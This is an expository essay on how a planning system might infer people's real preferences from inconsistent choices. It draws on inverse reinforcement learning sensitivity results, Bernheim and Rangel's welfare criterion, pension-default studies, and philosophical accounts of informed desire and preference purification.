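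Learning worked best when the program was given what the choosers wanted in some tasks, as it was for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. A planner might find human equivalents in games, since most people who sit down to play chess want to win. But the method assumes that a person makes the same kinds of mistake in every task, and Shah and colleagues doubt that people do. A person's mistakes at chess may reveal little about their mistakes in choosing food. The neural network also did worse than an exact model where one was available. For perfect choosers, it captured about 87 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 98 per cent for an exact model.

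*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told language models what to prioritise and then observed their choices. A program that fitted preferences and errors together predicted further choices better than one that took the instructions as the models' preferences and assumed perfect choice. Its advantage was smaller when the other program also allowed for errors, but it still predicted better. The models therefore seemed to depart from their instructions systematically. The paper leaves several explanations open, including that the models translate instructions into choices in their own way and that the researchers' assumptions about errors were wrong. Better prediction did not show where the departures came from, even though the researchers had written down the intended wants in advance.

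### How much a slightly wrong model matters

A planner will never have a perfect model of human error, so it needs to know how much damage an imperfect one does. Assuming the wrong kind of error can do more harm than the error itself. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), treating every chooser as a softmax chooser hurt the inference far more than irrational behaviour did when the program knew the type of irrationality. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small prize nearby because she can't see the large one further off. A program that assumes she saw both will infer that the distant prize is not worth much more to her.

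Researchers disagree about how much damage smaller mistakes in the assumed model do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the assumed model can be arbitrarily close to the true one and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions the observer records, a case they think is unlikely in practice.

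They then proved that, under certain conditions, the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model. Roughly, the conditions rule out a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla and switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Data from simulated choosers with several biases fitted this result, as did data from ten people landing a spacecraft in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early, and the program's estimate of their goal improved as the assumed model came closer to how they played. But the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and a person's welfare has many more parts. Hong and colleagues also warn that when the conditions fail, an inference could be badly wrong without anybody knowing.

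Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. Two sets of rewards can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders, if all the numbers are small. Using a measure based on rankings, Skalse and Abate found that the standard methods can't guarantee a good answer if they assume even a slightly wrong discount rate (the weight a person gives to later rewards relative to earlier ones) or a slightly wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes.

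Large gains and losses at different times can cancel out in a person's choices. Suppose a big night out brings Ana a gain of 900 now and a loss of 1,000 next year, and she gives next year 0.90 of the weight of this one. The two balance, so softmax predicts she goes half the time. A program that gives next year a weight of 0.89 values the night out at 900 − 890 = 10. To explain why she goes only half the time, the program has to include a hidden loss of 10 that doesn't exist. If the suppers she chooses between differ in value by one unit, that false loss is larger than any of her real preferences about food.

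A wrong value of α in the softmax formula is one mistake that Skalse and Abate found harmless. It leaves the ranking of one person's options unchanged, and their measure ignores the scale of the rewards. But a planner that adds people's welfare together can't ignore the scale. If it thinks Ana chooses more carelessly than she does, it will overestimate how strongly she prefers pizza and give her suppers too much weight relative to her neighbour's.

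The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate describe the worst case, and they suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid it. Hong and colleagues describe what happens on average when people are reasonably well behaved. The worst case matters more for a planner than for a researcher using a landing game, because the planner changes the situation in which people choose. Hong and colleagues also point out that some environments magnify small errors in the inferred reward. A planner that searched millions of possible prices for the largest predicted gain could easily pick one where the prediction was wrong.

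### Common sense learned from text

Language models seem a natural place to look for the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share assumptions about wants and errors. If so, people's writing should contain many traces of them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people discuss what others want, excuse their lapses and mock their self-deception. A model trained on it is unlikely to describe the cake eater as someone who hates cake but perversely eats it.

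The theorem still applies because writing is human behaviour too. A system can learn to reproduce people's judgements about each other without any evidence that the judgements are correct. To use them, the planner has to assume that they are usually correct. This is reasonable for the man and his cake, but people disagree about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite a study of a gambling puzzle in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A language model has to favour some of these judgements over others, and its answer may depend on its training text or the wording of the request.

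Experiments on language models' own choices give another reason for caution. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model follows softmax exactly when it has to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), whereas softmax only approximates human choice. Even so, the scores recovered from the models' choices are not pure preferences. The models were coherent about the economic content of their choices, but they often gave different weights to identical investment portfolios when the labels or the order changed. A program that took the scores at face value might record a preference for whatever came first on the list. The models were choosing for themselves, not judging people, but a planner that asked a model whether Ana's pizza was a mistake should check that rewording the question doesn't change the answer.

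Common sense is also vague about amounts. Most people would agree that a tired person gives too much weight to an easy supper, but few could say by how much, and a planner needs a figure to decide whether to add £3 to the price. In Evans and colleagues' program, the strength of temptation is an explicit number, so an economist can change it and see how the inference changes, and Ana can say if it is wrong for her. If a language model's output is only that Ana would rather cook, that conclusion depends on a similar figure that isn't shown.

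Text can supply the missing assumptions, but it also tends to hide them. A planner could make them explicit by asking the language model to propose specific ones, for example that people give an evening's comfort twice the weight they would give it the next morning. It could then repeat the inference with weights of one, one and a half, two and three. If Ana appears to prefer cooking at every weight, the conclusion doesn't depend much on that guess. If she appears to prefer pizza at one and cooking at two, the planner can't determine from her orders alone which she wants.

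## Telling a mistake from a preference

Suppose the delivery app asks Ana at breakfast what she wants for supper, and she picks cooking, but by the evening she would pick pizza. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge welfare from such conflicting choices without first working out what the person really wants. They rank two options by the person's choices if those choices agree, and otherwise leave the options unranked.

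In their scheme, a choice situation has two parts, written (X, d). X is the set of options. The other part, d, is the frame, a feature such as a default or the order of a list that may affect the choice but makes no difference to what the options are worth. C(X, d) stands for whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation. Option x is then better than y for the person if

y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

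In words, the person never chooses y when x is available. This table shows the test applied to Ana's suppers, assuming her choices from the full menu fit the same pattern.

| Pair | At breakfast | In the evening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza, soup | pizza | pizza | pizza is better |
| soup, cooking | cooking | soup | no ranking |
| pizza, cooking | cooking | pizza | no ranking |

This shows that a planner should not replace Ana's pizza with soup, but it gives no evidence about whether the planner should add £3 to the price of the pizza to encourage her to cook.

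The rankings that survive are safe to act on because they can't run in a circle. Suppose pizza were better than soup, soup better than cooking, and cooking better than pizza. With all three on the menu, pizza would rule out soup, soup would rule out cooking, and cooking would rule out pizza, so Ana could choose nothing. As long as she would choose something from every menu, no such circle exists, and a planner can't lead her through a series of "improvements" back to where she started. A planner using this criterion also never overrules her, since anything she would choose from a menu in some frame counts as one of her best options on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel proved that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs.

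This caution means that a single exception removes a ranking. If Ana took pizza over cooking on 364 evenings and cooked once because the app had listed cooking first, the two would be unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that a record covering every conceivable frame might contain so many conflicts that choice would be almost useless as a guide. Errors that never vary, on the other hand, produce a wrong ranking. If the drinker mistakenly orders another glass in every frame, the glass counts as better for him.

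Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) note in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* that some economists consider the criterion too coarse. Bernheim and Rangel reply that it leaves options unranked only to the extent that people's choices are inconsistent. Suppose that seeing a random number beforehand can move the most Ana would pay for a bottle of wine anywhere between £8 and £14. By the criterion, she is better off buying at £7 and not buying at £15, but it doesn't settle which is better at prices between £8 and £14. If the number only moved her limit between £10.90 and £11.10, a planner could ignore the effect. Bernheim also argued in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) that defining welfare by choice avoids assumptions about people's underlying goals that may be impossible to verify. On this view, nobody has to assume that people have consistent hidden preferences.

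This answer works well for wine, but less well for drinking or retirement saving, where one person's choices can vary widely and a planner most needs a ranking.

### Which choices to set aside

A planner can get more rankings by ignoring some situations. If Ana never chooses an option in the full record, she never chooses it in any part of it, so shortening the record can only add rankings of this kind. But the added rankings depend on which situations the planner ignores. Cooking is Ana's best supper if the planner drops the evening column from the table, while pizza is best if it drops the breakfast column.

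Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices made in situations where the person misperceived the options. They call a choice a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation and the person's choices in sound situations contradict it. For example, someone might make one choice when they hear the options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the first choice is the better guide to what they want, because they may not have been able to read the writing. Similarly, American visitors to Britain step in front of cars because they look left for traffic, not because they want to be hit. They are mistaken about what will happen when they step off the kerb.

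They apply the same reasoning to addiction. Citing neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use damages the system the brain uses to predict rewards, so that it malfunctions when addicts see things they associate with the drug. They would therefore disregard what addicts choose near such cues and rely on commitments the addicts make beforehand. This argument is easier to dispute than the one about traffic because it depends on a theory of how the brain works.

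Asking Ana which of her choices to trust doesn't solve the problem, because her answer may depend on when she is asked. At breakfast, she may well trust the choice she made at breakfast. Bernheim and Rangel treat her answer as another choice, made in a frame of its own. Asking her which answer to trust raises the same problem again, and this can repeat indefinitely. The planner also can't rely on whichever choice is more common, because anyone can create more frames by changing the colour of the menu, and the rarest frame may be the one in which she understands the options best.

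They suggest instead that economists mark some situations as provisionally suspect, report their conclusions with and without them, and settle disputes with evidence about attention, memory and understanding. Shopping records contain little of that evidence. In the usual model of limited attention, a person picks the best option among those they notice. Under this model, perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences, because someone who noticed only the item they took would look just as consistent. Freer and Nosratabadi applied the model to data from an experiment and could not recover any preferences for 63 per cent of the participants. When they assumed that everyone compares at least two options before choosing, they recovered some preferences for every participant, though only about a third of what they would have recovered by assuming full attention. The model fitted the data almost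 as well with the added assumption, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

Even perfect evidence about attention would not settle what Ana should have for supper, since she understands the options both at breakfast and in the evening. Some people would favour the choice she makes at breakfast, because she isn't tempted then. Others would favour her evening choice, because only then can she feel how tired she is. Bernheim and Rangel describe this disagreement and say that choice patterns alone can't resolve it. Anyone who favours one choice is judging which of Ana's views should override the others.

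Deciding what counts as a frame takes judgement too. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The hour when Ana chooses belongs to the frame, because it's a fact about her choosing. They count hunger as part of the option, since it changes what eating is like. Tiredness changes what cooking is like, but it may also lead Ana to exaggerate the effort, so it belongs partly to the option and partly to the frame. They admit that economists will disagree about where to draw the line.

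### What a pension default reveals

Often a planner sees a person choose only once, under one frame. Imagine a firm where 40 per cent of new staff join the pension when they have to opt in, and 85 per cent stay in it when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, showed what can be learned from figures like these under four assumptions:

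1. The default does not change how much anyone wants the pension.
2. The same kinds of people face each default.
3. People who would choose the same way under both defaults want what they choose.
4. Defaults only pull people towards the default, so nobody joins under opt-in who would leave under opt-out.

The 40 per cent who opt in would also have stayed in under the other default, so they consistently want the pension. The 15 per cent who opt out consistently don't. The other 45 per cent follow the default. Among the consistent choosers, the share who want the pension is

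40 / (40 + 15) = 73 per cent

To apply that figure to the whole staff, the planner needs a fifth assumption, that people who follow the default want the pension as often as people who don't. Without it, the share of all staff who want the pension is 40 + 45s per cent, where s is the share of followers who want it. The total could be anywhere from 40 to 85 per cent, and it is a majority if more than about 22 per cent of followers want the pension.

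One reason to doubt the fifth assumption is that people fill in a form when they have a lot to gain. If the pension is worth thousands to those who want it and costs the others little, people who want it will be over-represented among those who ignore the default.

Goldin and Reck tested the assumption with records from a large American health care and insurance firm that switched its pension from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Participation was 49.1 per cent under the old rule and 85.9 per cent under the new one. By the same arithmetic, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those wanted the pension. When Goldin and Reck divided the staff by pay, age, sex and race, they found that in groups with more consistent choosers, a larger share of those choosers wanted the pension. We would not expect this pattern if the fifth assumption held, so 77.7 per cent is probably too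 high for the staff as a whole.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want in | Share of all staff who want in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They resemble consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They resemble consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They have too little at stake to override the default | 56% | 69% |

All three specific estimates put the share of staff who want the pension at a clear majority. The fourth assumption matters more than it seems to. If some people do the opposite of whatever the default is, the same records show only that the share is at least 35 per cent.

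A planner could also test the fifth assumption with an experiment. Suppose it gives half the staff in the imaginary firm a much shorter form. Among them, opt-in enrolment rises from 40 to 45 per cent, and opt-out enrolment falls from 85 to 75 per cent. The shorter form has made another 15 per cent of these staff choose consistently, 5 per cent for the pension and 10 per cent against it. Only a third of these former followers want the pension, so applying the 73 per cent to them would have been a serious error. Goldin and Reck propose this kind of test. It works if the form changes how easily people can act on their wishes without changing the wishes.

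The third assumption is harder to check, because a person can make the same mistake under both defaults. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent choosers appeared not to want the pension. They may have given too little weight to old age, or they may have expected to leave before the employer's contributions became theirs, which took two years. Groups whose members tended to stay longer wanted the pension more, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first.

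A planner can't learn much about one person from this. If Ana works at the imaginary firm and opts out when the default is to be in, the planner has good evidence that she doesn't want the pension. If she stays in, it has very little evidence of what she wants, since 45 of every 85 people who stay in under that rule are just following the default. Even if the planner knew that she wanted the pension, it wouldn't know how much. To measure that, Goldin and Reck would need to see how choices respond to price.

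### Evidence that a particular choice was a mistake

The most direct evidence of a mistake is that the chooser misunderstood the options. If Ana leaves the pension because she thinks she would lose the money on changing jobs, a planner can check that belief against the rules. But this test finds only the misunderstandings that somebody thinks to ask about. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it missed a substantial share of the bad choices in tasks that involved no risk and had an objectively best answer. A misunderstanding also doesn't prove that the choice was wrong, since people sometimes pick the right option for the wrong reason.

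Another test is to see what better-informed people choose. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found in 2015 that pharmacists are less likely than other shoppers to pay extra for branded headache remedies. The branded and unbranded pills contain the same drug, so shoppers who pay extra are probably making a mistake. The comparison is much weaker when tastes matter. A dietitian knows more than Ana about vegetables but may also like them more, or mind cooking after work less. If the planner treats the dietitian's supper as the one Ana would choose if she knew more, it repeats the fifth assumption of the pension example, that the people whose choices we trust want the same things as everyone else.

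The last test is to show people a conflict among their own choices and let them decide whether to change any of them. Bernheim and Rangel's objection to asking Ana which choice to trust applies here too, because her revised choice is also made in a frame. The best reply is that she now has strictly more information, since she can see both choices and the principle that connects them. But new information can't help much if the conflict comes from tiredness that will recur.

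### Caution about risk

Economists have used the revision test mainly on gambles. Parson wants his planner's model to handle uncertainty properly, and the planner can't price insurance without deciding whether Ana's caution is a preference or a mistake.

Ana takes a sure £15 over an 80 per cent chance of £20, although the gamble pays £16 on average. But if both chances are divided by four, she chooses a 20 per cent chance of £20 over a 25 per cent chance of £15. Many people switch in the same way, and economists call this the common ratio effect. It violates a rule called independence, because the second choice is the same as the first except that, whichever option she picks, Ana first faces a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing.

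Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked whether people see such violations as errors. They studied six rules, or axioms, including independence and transitivity, using lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Participants first decided, for each axiom, whether to let it determine a choice for them. For someone who accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the axiom would select A over C. To check whether participants would accept any rule they were offered, the researchers mixed in six rules that reversed the axioms, including one that would select C over A.

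In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed rules about 10 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of participants accepted all six axioms. Yet people who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as people who hadn't. The researchers then showed participants where their lottery choices broke an axiom they had accepted, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do some of both or change nothing. In 47 per cent of cases participants changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13 per cent they dropped the axiom. In just over a third they kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it.

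This is good evidence that people make some mistakes by their own standards, but it doesn't show that caution is one of them. Ana could remove her conflict by taking the gamble the first time or by taking the likelier prize the second time, and somebody who is always cautious can satisfy all six axioms. The 47 per cent is also an average over all the axioms, including transitivity, which applies just as much to choices without risk, such as what to have for supper. A planner using this test would have to leave alone the choices of people who dropped the axiom, and it couldn't clearly tell whether people who left the conflict unresolved had made a mistake.

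Herweg, Hippel and colleagues modified the design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) and got a very different result. Between about 40 and just over 80 per cent of participants accepted each axiom at the start, and nearly 70 per cent of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped the axiom. The comparison is rough, partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck had no conflict to show people who rejected an axiom from the start and then broke it. Still, a planner shouldn't rely on either figure when the result depends this much on the design.

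Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting bad choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people, and the results conflicted. The first looked for misunderstanding, which did not explain either the common ratio effect or caution over small sums. The second used how confident people said they were, and it cast doubt on the choices that did *not* show these patterns. The third compared lotteries with similar-looking tasks that involved no risk. People showed the same patterns in those tasks, where the patterns could only be errors, which suggested that they were errors in the lotteries too.

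The researchers found problems with both of the newer methods. People often reported low confidence because they were unsure their luck would hold or liked two options almost equally, not because they thought they had chosen badly. And many of those who showed the patterns in the riskless tasks had mistakenly thought that the tasks involved risk. Among people who understood that these tasks had no risk, the patterns were much weaker in them but still strong in the lotteries. This removes most of this particular case for treating caution as an error, but it doesn't prove that caution is a preference, because the test for misunderstanding misses many errors. A planner that prices Ana's insurance should correct her if she has the odds wrong, and otherwise treat her caution as a preference.

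### How sure a planner should be

All these tests look for errors in how people understand their options or pick among them. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could show that a person had the wrong goals if she understood everything and chose accordingly. When economists claim to have found such a case, the person has often just overlooked a consequence. If Bernheim and colleagues are right, a planner may tell Ana what pizza does to her blood pressure, but it can't use these tests to show that she cares too little about her blood pressure.

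Bernheim and colleagues also think it is worse to label a good choice as bad than to miss a bad one, and they draw on classical liberalism to argue for a high standard of proof before anyone overrules a free choice. This value judgement strongly affects when a planner intervenes. If wrongly correcting Ana is k times as bad as leaving a real mistake alone, the planner should step in only when the probability of a mistake is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50 per cent when the two errors are equally bad, and 80 per cent when a wrongful correction is four times as bad.

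The planner can't infer k from Ana's choices. Parson's presumption that people know what they value suggests that k should be high. A doctor treating addicts might want a lower k, because uncorrected mistakes can kill. A planner that needs to be 80 per cent sure should leave the price of pizza alone for now, since Ana understands both options and nobody has yet shown her that her breakfast and evening choices conflict.

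## Considered preferences: what a person would want on reflection

If somebody showed Ana the conflict, she would know more than she did at breakfast or in the evening. Several philosophers go further and propose that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes. A person's considered preference is what they would prefer after adequate information and reflection, and Parson's first condition requires the planner to find it.

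### Informed desires and ideal advisers

Richard Brandt gave one of the most detailed accounts in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at the moments when they bear on a desire, without anyone praising, blaming or persuading her. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure. Each time Ana opened the delivery app, for example, she might picture how she feels an hour after a pizza and remember that five pizzas a week cost her £3,120 a year. If she would still want the pizza after a month of this, her desire is rational by Brandt's test.

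In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences more briefly, as the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He described only these ideal conditions and, unlike Brandt, gave no process that somebody could at least begin. Like Parson, he wanted to use true preferences to add people's welfare together, and he left antisocial ones such as envy and malice out of the sum.

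Both definitions give odd results when a person's ignorance is part of the situation. If Ana knew everything, she would not want a blood test, because she would already know the result. But the test may still be good for the actual Ana, who doesn't know it. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) avoids this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser. It proposes that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want, given the actual person's position.

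Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows this and would want him to want clear fluids instead.

Railton also held that something can be good for a person only if it could attract them, at least if they were rational and aware of the facts. This rules out an objective list that counts friendship as good for a hermit who would have no interest in it however much he reflected.

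In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same idea to AI, suggesting that a very powerful AI system should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A planner can't adopt that restriction as it stands, because it has to decide whether to tax pizza even if perfectly informed people would still disagree about pizza. It therefore needs a separate extrapolation for each person.

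### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Sobel doubted that such an adviser is possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that nobody can compare two very different lives, such as a nun's and a trader's, without knowing what each is like from the inside. If the adviser lives them one after another, her memories of the earlier lives alter her experience of the later ones. Somebody who remembers ten years in Paris can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in one village and know nothing else. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she would have to compare an enormous number of lives lived by conflicting values, and we have no particular reason to trust her comparison.

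Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem about character. What people notice and enjoy in a life depends on their temperament. A timid adviser wouldn't learn what climbing mountains is like for a bold person. An adviser who could take on any temperament would understand more, but it is unclear what would make her a version of Ana rather than of somebody else.

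A planner could ask only what Ana would want for supper if she knew the facts that bear on this choice. An adviser who knew her health, her budget and how she would feel after a month of cooking could compare pizza with vegetables, and facts about other possible lives, such as a nun's, would make no difference. But it is hard to know when to stop adding facts. Ana might switch from pizza to cooking after learning what pizza does to her blood pressure, then switch back after learning how little one meal matters to somebody who walks to work.

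Another repair replaces the single adviser with several. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested a kind of parliament made up of versions of the person, each with large but partial experience. One Ana might have cooked every night for a year, and another might have had a heart attack at fifty. None would need to hold all the lives in mind at once. If nearly all of them gave the same advice, the planner would have some reason to trust it. If they disagreed, the result would depend on which versions were included and how their votes were counted, and Ana's own desires may not settle either question.

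### Whether there would be one answer

Even when information is limited, its presentation can change what a person wants. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman pointed out that words, pictures and diagrams can all represent the same fact vividly, and that each may produce a different desire. A film of a heart operation might put Ana off pizza for years, while a chart of her risk might not. Brandt asks for the facts to be as vivid as possible, but that doesn't tell us whether to show her the film or the chart. Too much vividness may also distort her preferences. A very close view of digestion could put her off eating altogether without teaching her anything about which supper is better.

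The order of experiences also matters. Someone who tries a quiet life after an exciting one may find it dull, though she might have loved it if it had come first. A planner that simulated Ana's reflection would have to choose an order and a style of presentation, and could often use those choices to steer her simulated reflection toward a particular answer.

The planner could guard against this by simulating many orders and styles of presentation and keeping only the preferences that appeared in all of them. Bernheim and Rangel treat frames the same way, and their approach has the same drawback that some options can't be ranked. For example, if the film led Ana to prefer one supper and the chart led her to prefer the other, the planner would have to leave the two unranked.

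### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Even if every version of the process gave the same answer, Ana might ask why she should care what her idealized self wants. Sobel observed that many people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. An idealized Ana who had known every pleasure and mastered every science might see ordinary human life the same way, and want the actual Ana to die.

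Railton's wording helps with some of this. His adviser has to say what she would want if she were about to be in Ana's position, with Ana's tastes and limits, so the adviser's own love of opera gives Ana no reason to go to one. But the wording doesn't guarantee that the adviser feels any kindness towards Ana. If we add that she wants only what is good for Ana, the definition becomes circular, because it then relies on an account of Ana's good, which is what it was meant to provide.

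Rosati's own proposal, in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), counts the adviser's wishes only if the actual person, when awake, calm and thinking clearly, would care what somebody in the adviser's position wanted for her. A planner could ask Ana which advisers she would listen to before it calculated anything. She might accept a version of herself who had slept well and seen her test results, but not one who had lived ten thousand lives. This makes the adviser less alien to the person, but it also lets people reject advisers for bad reasons. A drinker, for example, might refuse to listen to any version of himself who had stopped drinking.

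### Preference purification

Many economists use a version of the same idea. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines it under the name "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An economist using this approach treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without them, and judges welfare by that. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the approach famous with *Nudge* (2008). They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, which is close to Harsanyi's definition.

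Han Bleichrodt and colleagues developed a numerical method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about medical risks, but the answers contradict each other. The doctor fits the answers with a model that includes two biases, a distorted sense of probability and extra weight on losses. The doctor then replaces the patient's figures for both with the unbiased values from standard decision theory, and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment. A planner could apply the same correction when choosing everyone's insurance.

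Infante and colleagues accept purification where there is an independent standard for what counts as a mistake. For example, some energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest deal. We can reasonably assume that they would prefer to pay less. But many inconsistent choices have no such standard. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while other students, choosing between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. The first figure may be too high or the second too low, but we have no independent way to tell which.

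Infante and colleagues argue that better reasoning need not help. They imagine Joe, who picks cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If the facts don't determine which food is better for him, he makes no reasoning error by choosing the one in front, so correcting all of Joe's errors would not stop the display from affecting his choice.

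They conclude that purification only works if some part of Joe already has a complete ranking of cake and fruit, and his ordinary psychology merely interferes with it. They call this part the inner rational agent and argue that psychology provides no evidence for it. Psychologists can explain the effect of the display by how Joe's attention affects the weight he gives to taste and health. Labeling one pattern of attention correct doesn't improve the explanation. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. The reflective system probably evolved later, to support the automatic one, so there is no obvious reason to think it could be the inner rational agent and rank everything by itself.

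### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. In Hausman's view, this is enough to show that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so he would prefer fruit if he made no mistake. Hausman treats preferences as evidence about welfare and doesn't think that satisfying them is itself what makes a life go well. He thinks they are better evidence once their flaws are removed.

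*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a rejoinder, fills in more of Joe's life. He thinks health and appearance matter a lot, but so do small pleasures. He admires people who keep resolutions, but not people who are slaves to them. When he is hungry at the counter, he weighs all this up and chooses the cake, then regrets it when he sees his waistline in the mirror and weighs the same things differently. Yet if he had gone out with too little money for cake, he might have stood at the counter regretting that instead.

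Hausman's conclusion follows only if Joe's view at the mirror reflects what he wants better than his choice at the counter does. Infante and colleagues point out that asking Joe which of the two is his true self may not help, for the same reason that asking Ana which of her choices to trust did not. Their objection doesn't show that Joe is wrong at the mirror, however. If he gave the same answer at the mirror, at his desk and at the counter after a pause, a planner would have better evidence of what he wants than a single regret provides.

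Another defence of purification asks what Joe would prefer if his attitudes were made consistent with as few changes as possible. Philosophers call this consistency among a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences structural rationality. It doesn't depend on how the attitudes came about, so this defence needs neither an inner reasoner nor a ranking that Joe already has. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to take the cake. Replacing the last intention with an intention to take the fruit makes his attitudes consistent, so fruit is his purified preference.

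But Joe would be just as consistent if he gave up on staying healthy, and that is also only one change. A defender can choose between the two changes using outside evidence, such as the fact that healthy people tend to live better. This is sensible if preferences are only evidence of welfare, as Hausman thinks. But the planner is then relying on a small objective list of what is good for people whenever Joe's own attitudes don't settle the question.

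### When nothing settles the answer

Such ties may be common. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes someone choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky with a long commute but close to the countryside. After an annoying journey she prefers the first, and after seeing pictures of nature in the estate agent's office she prefers the second. Thoma grants that rationality requires her to keep to one ranking, since otherwise an agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could keep taking her money. But either ranking would satisfy that requirement. If her desires don't fix how much countryside is worth an extra half-hour on the train, there is no fact yet about which flat is better for her.

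Thoma thinks it is a fallacy to infer that an economist can measure people's welfare precisely before they have precise preferences, just because they ought to have them. Better data wouldn't help, because the precise preferences don't exist yet. Economists can avoid the mistake by leaving some options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or by ranking them on objective grounds and no longer claiming to defer to the person.

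When the planner considers the £3 charge for Ana's pizza, it might find that she values both an easy evening and a healthy meal, and that neither reflection nor consistency determines how much of one she would give up for the other. She could settle this by deciding to be someone who cooks on weekdays. Her decision might be arbitrary, but it would be hers, and the planner could then help her keep to it. If the planner chose the trade-off for her, it would be inventing a preference and charging her for not acting on it.

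Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, reach a similar result with four axioms. Roughly, they are:

- **Normative individualism:** a person's own preferences are the standard for that person's welfare.
- **Behavioural context-independence:** what a person chooses doesn't vary with the context.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is good for the person doesn't vary with the context.
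- **Consumer sovereignty:** what the person chooses is the guide to what is good for them.

Joe's choice between cake and fruit depends on which is at the front, which violates behavioural context-independence. If his choices are still the guide to his good, then cake is better for him when it is at the front, and fruit is better when fruit is. Purification avoids this conclusion by giving up consumer sovereignty and keeping normative context-independence. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this axiom has only limited support once behaviour depends on context, and that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices. They call this an impossibility result, but it concerns only a general method, so a planner could still correct customers who overpay for electricity.

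### Desires about desires

Parson also wants the model to reflect how a person wants to be, as distinct from what the person would choose with better information. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) provided the usual terms for this. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt contrasted an addict who hates his craving with one who is content with it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts, in a sense, against his own will.

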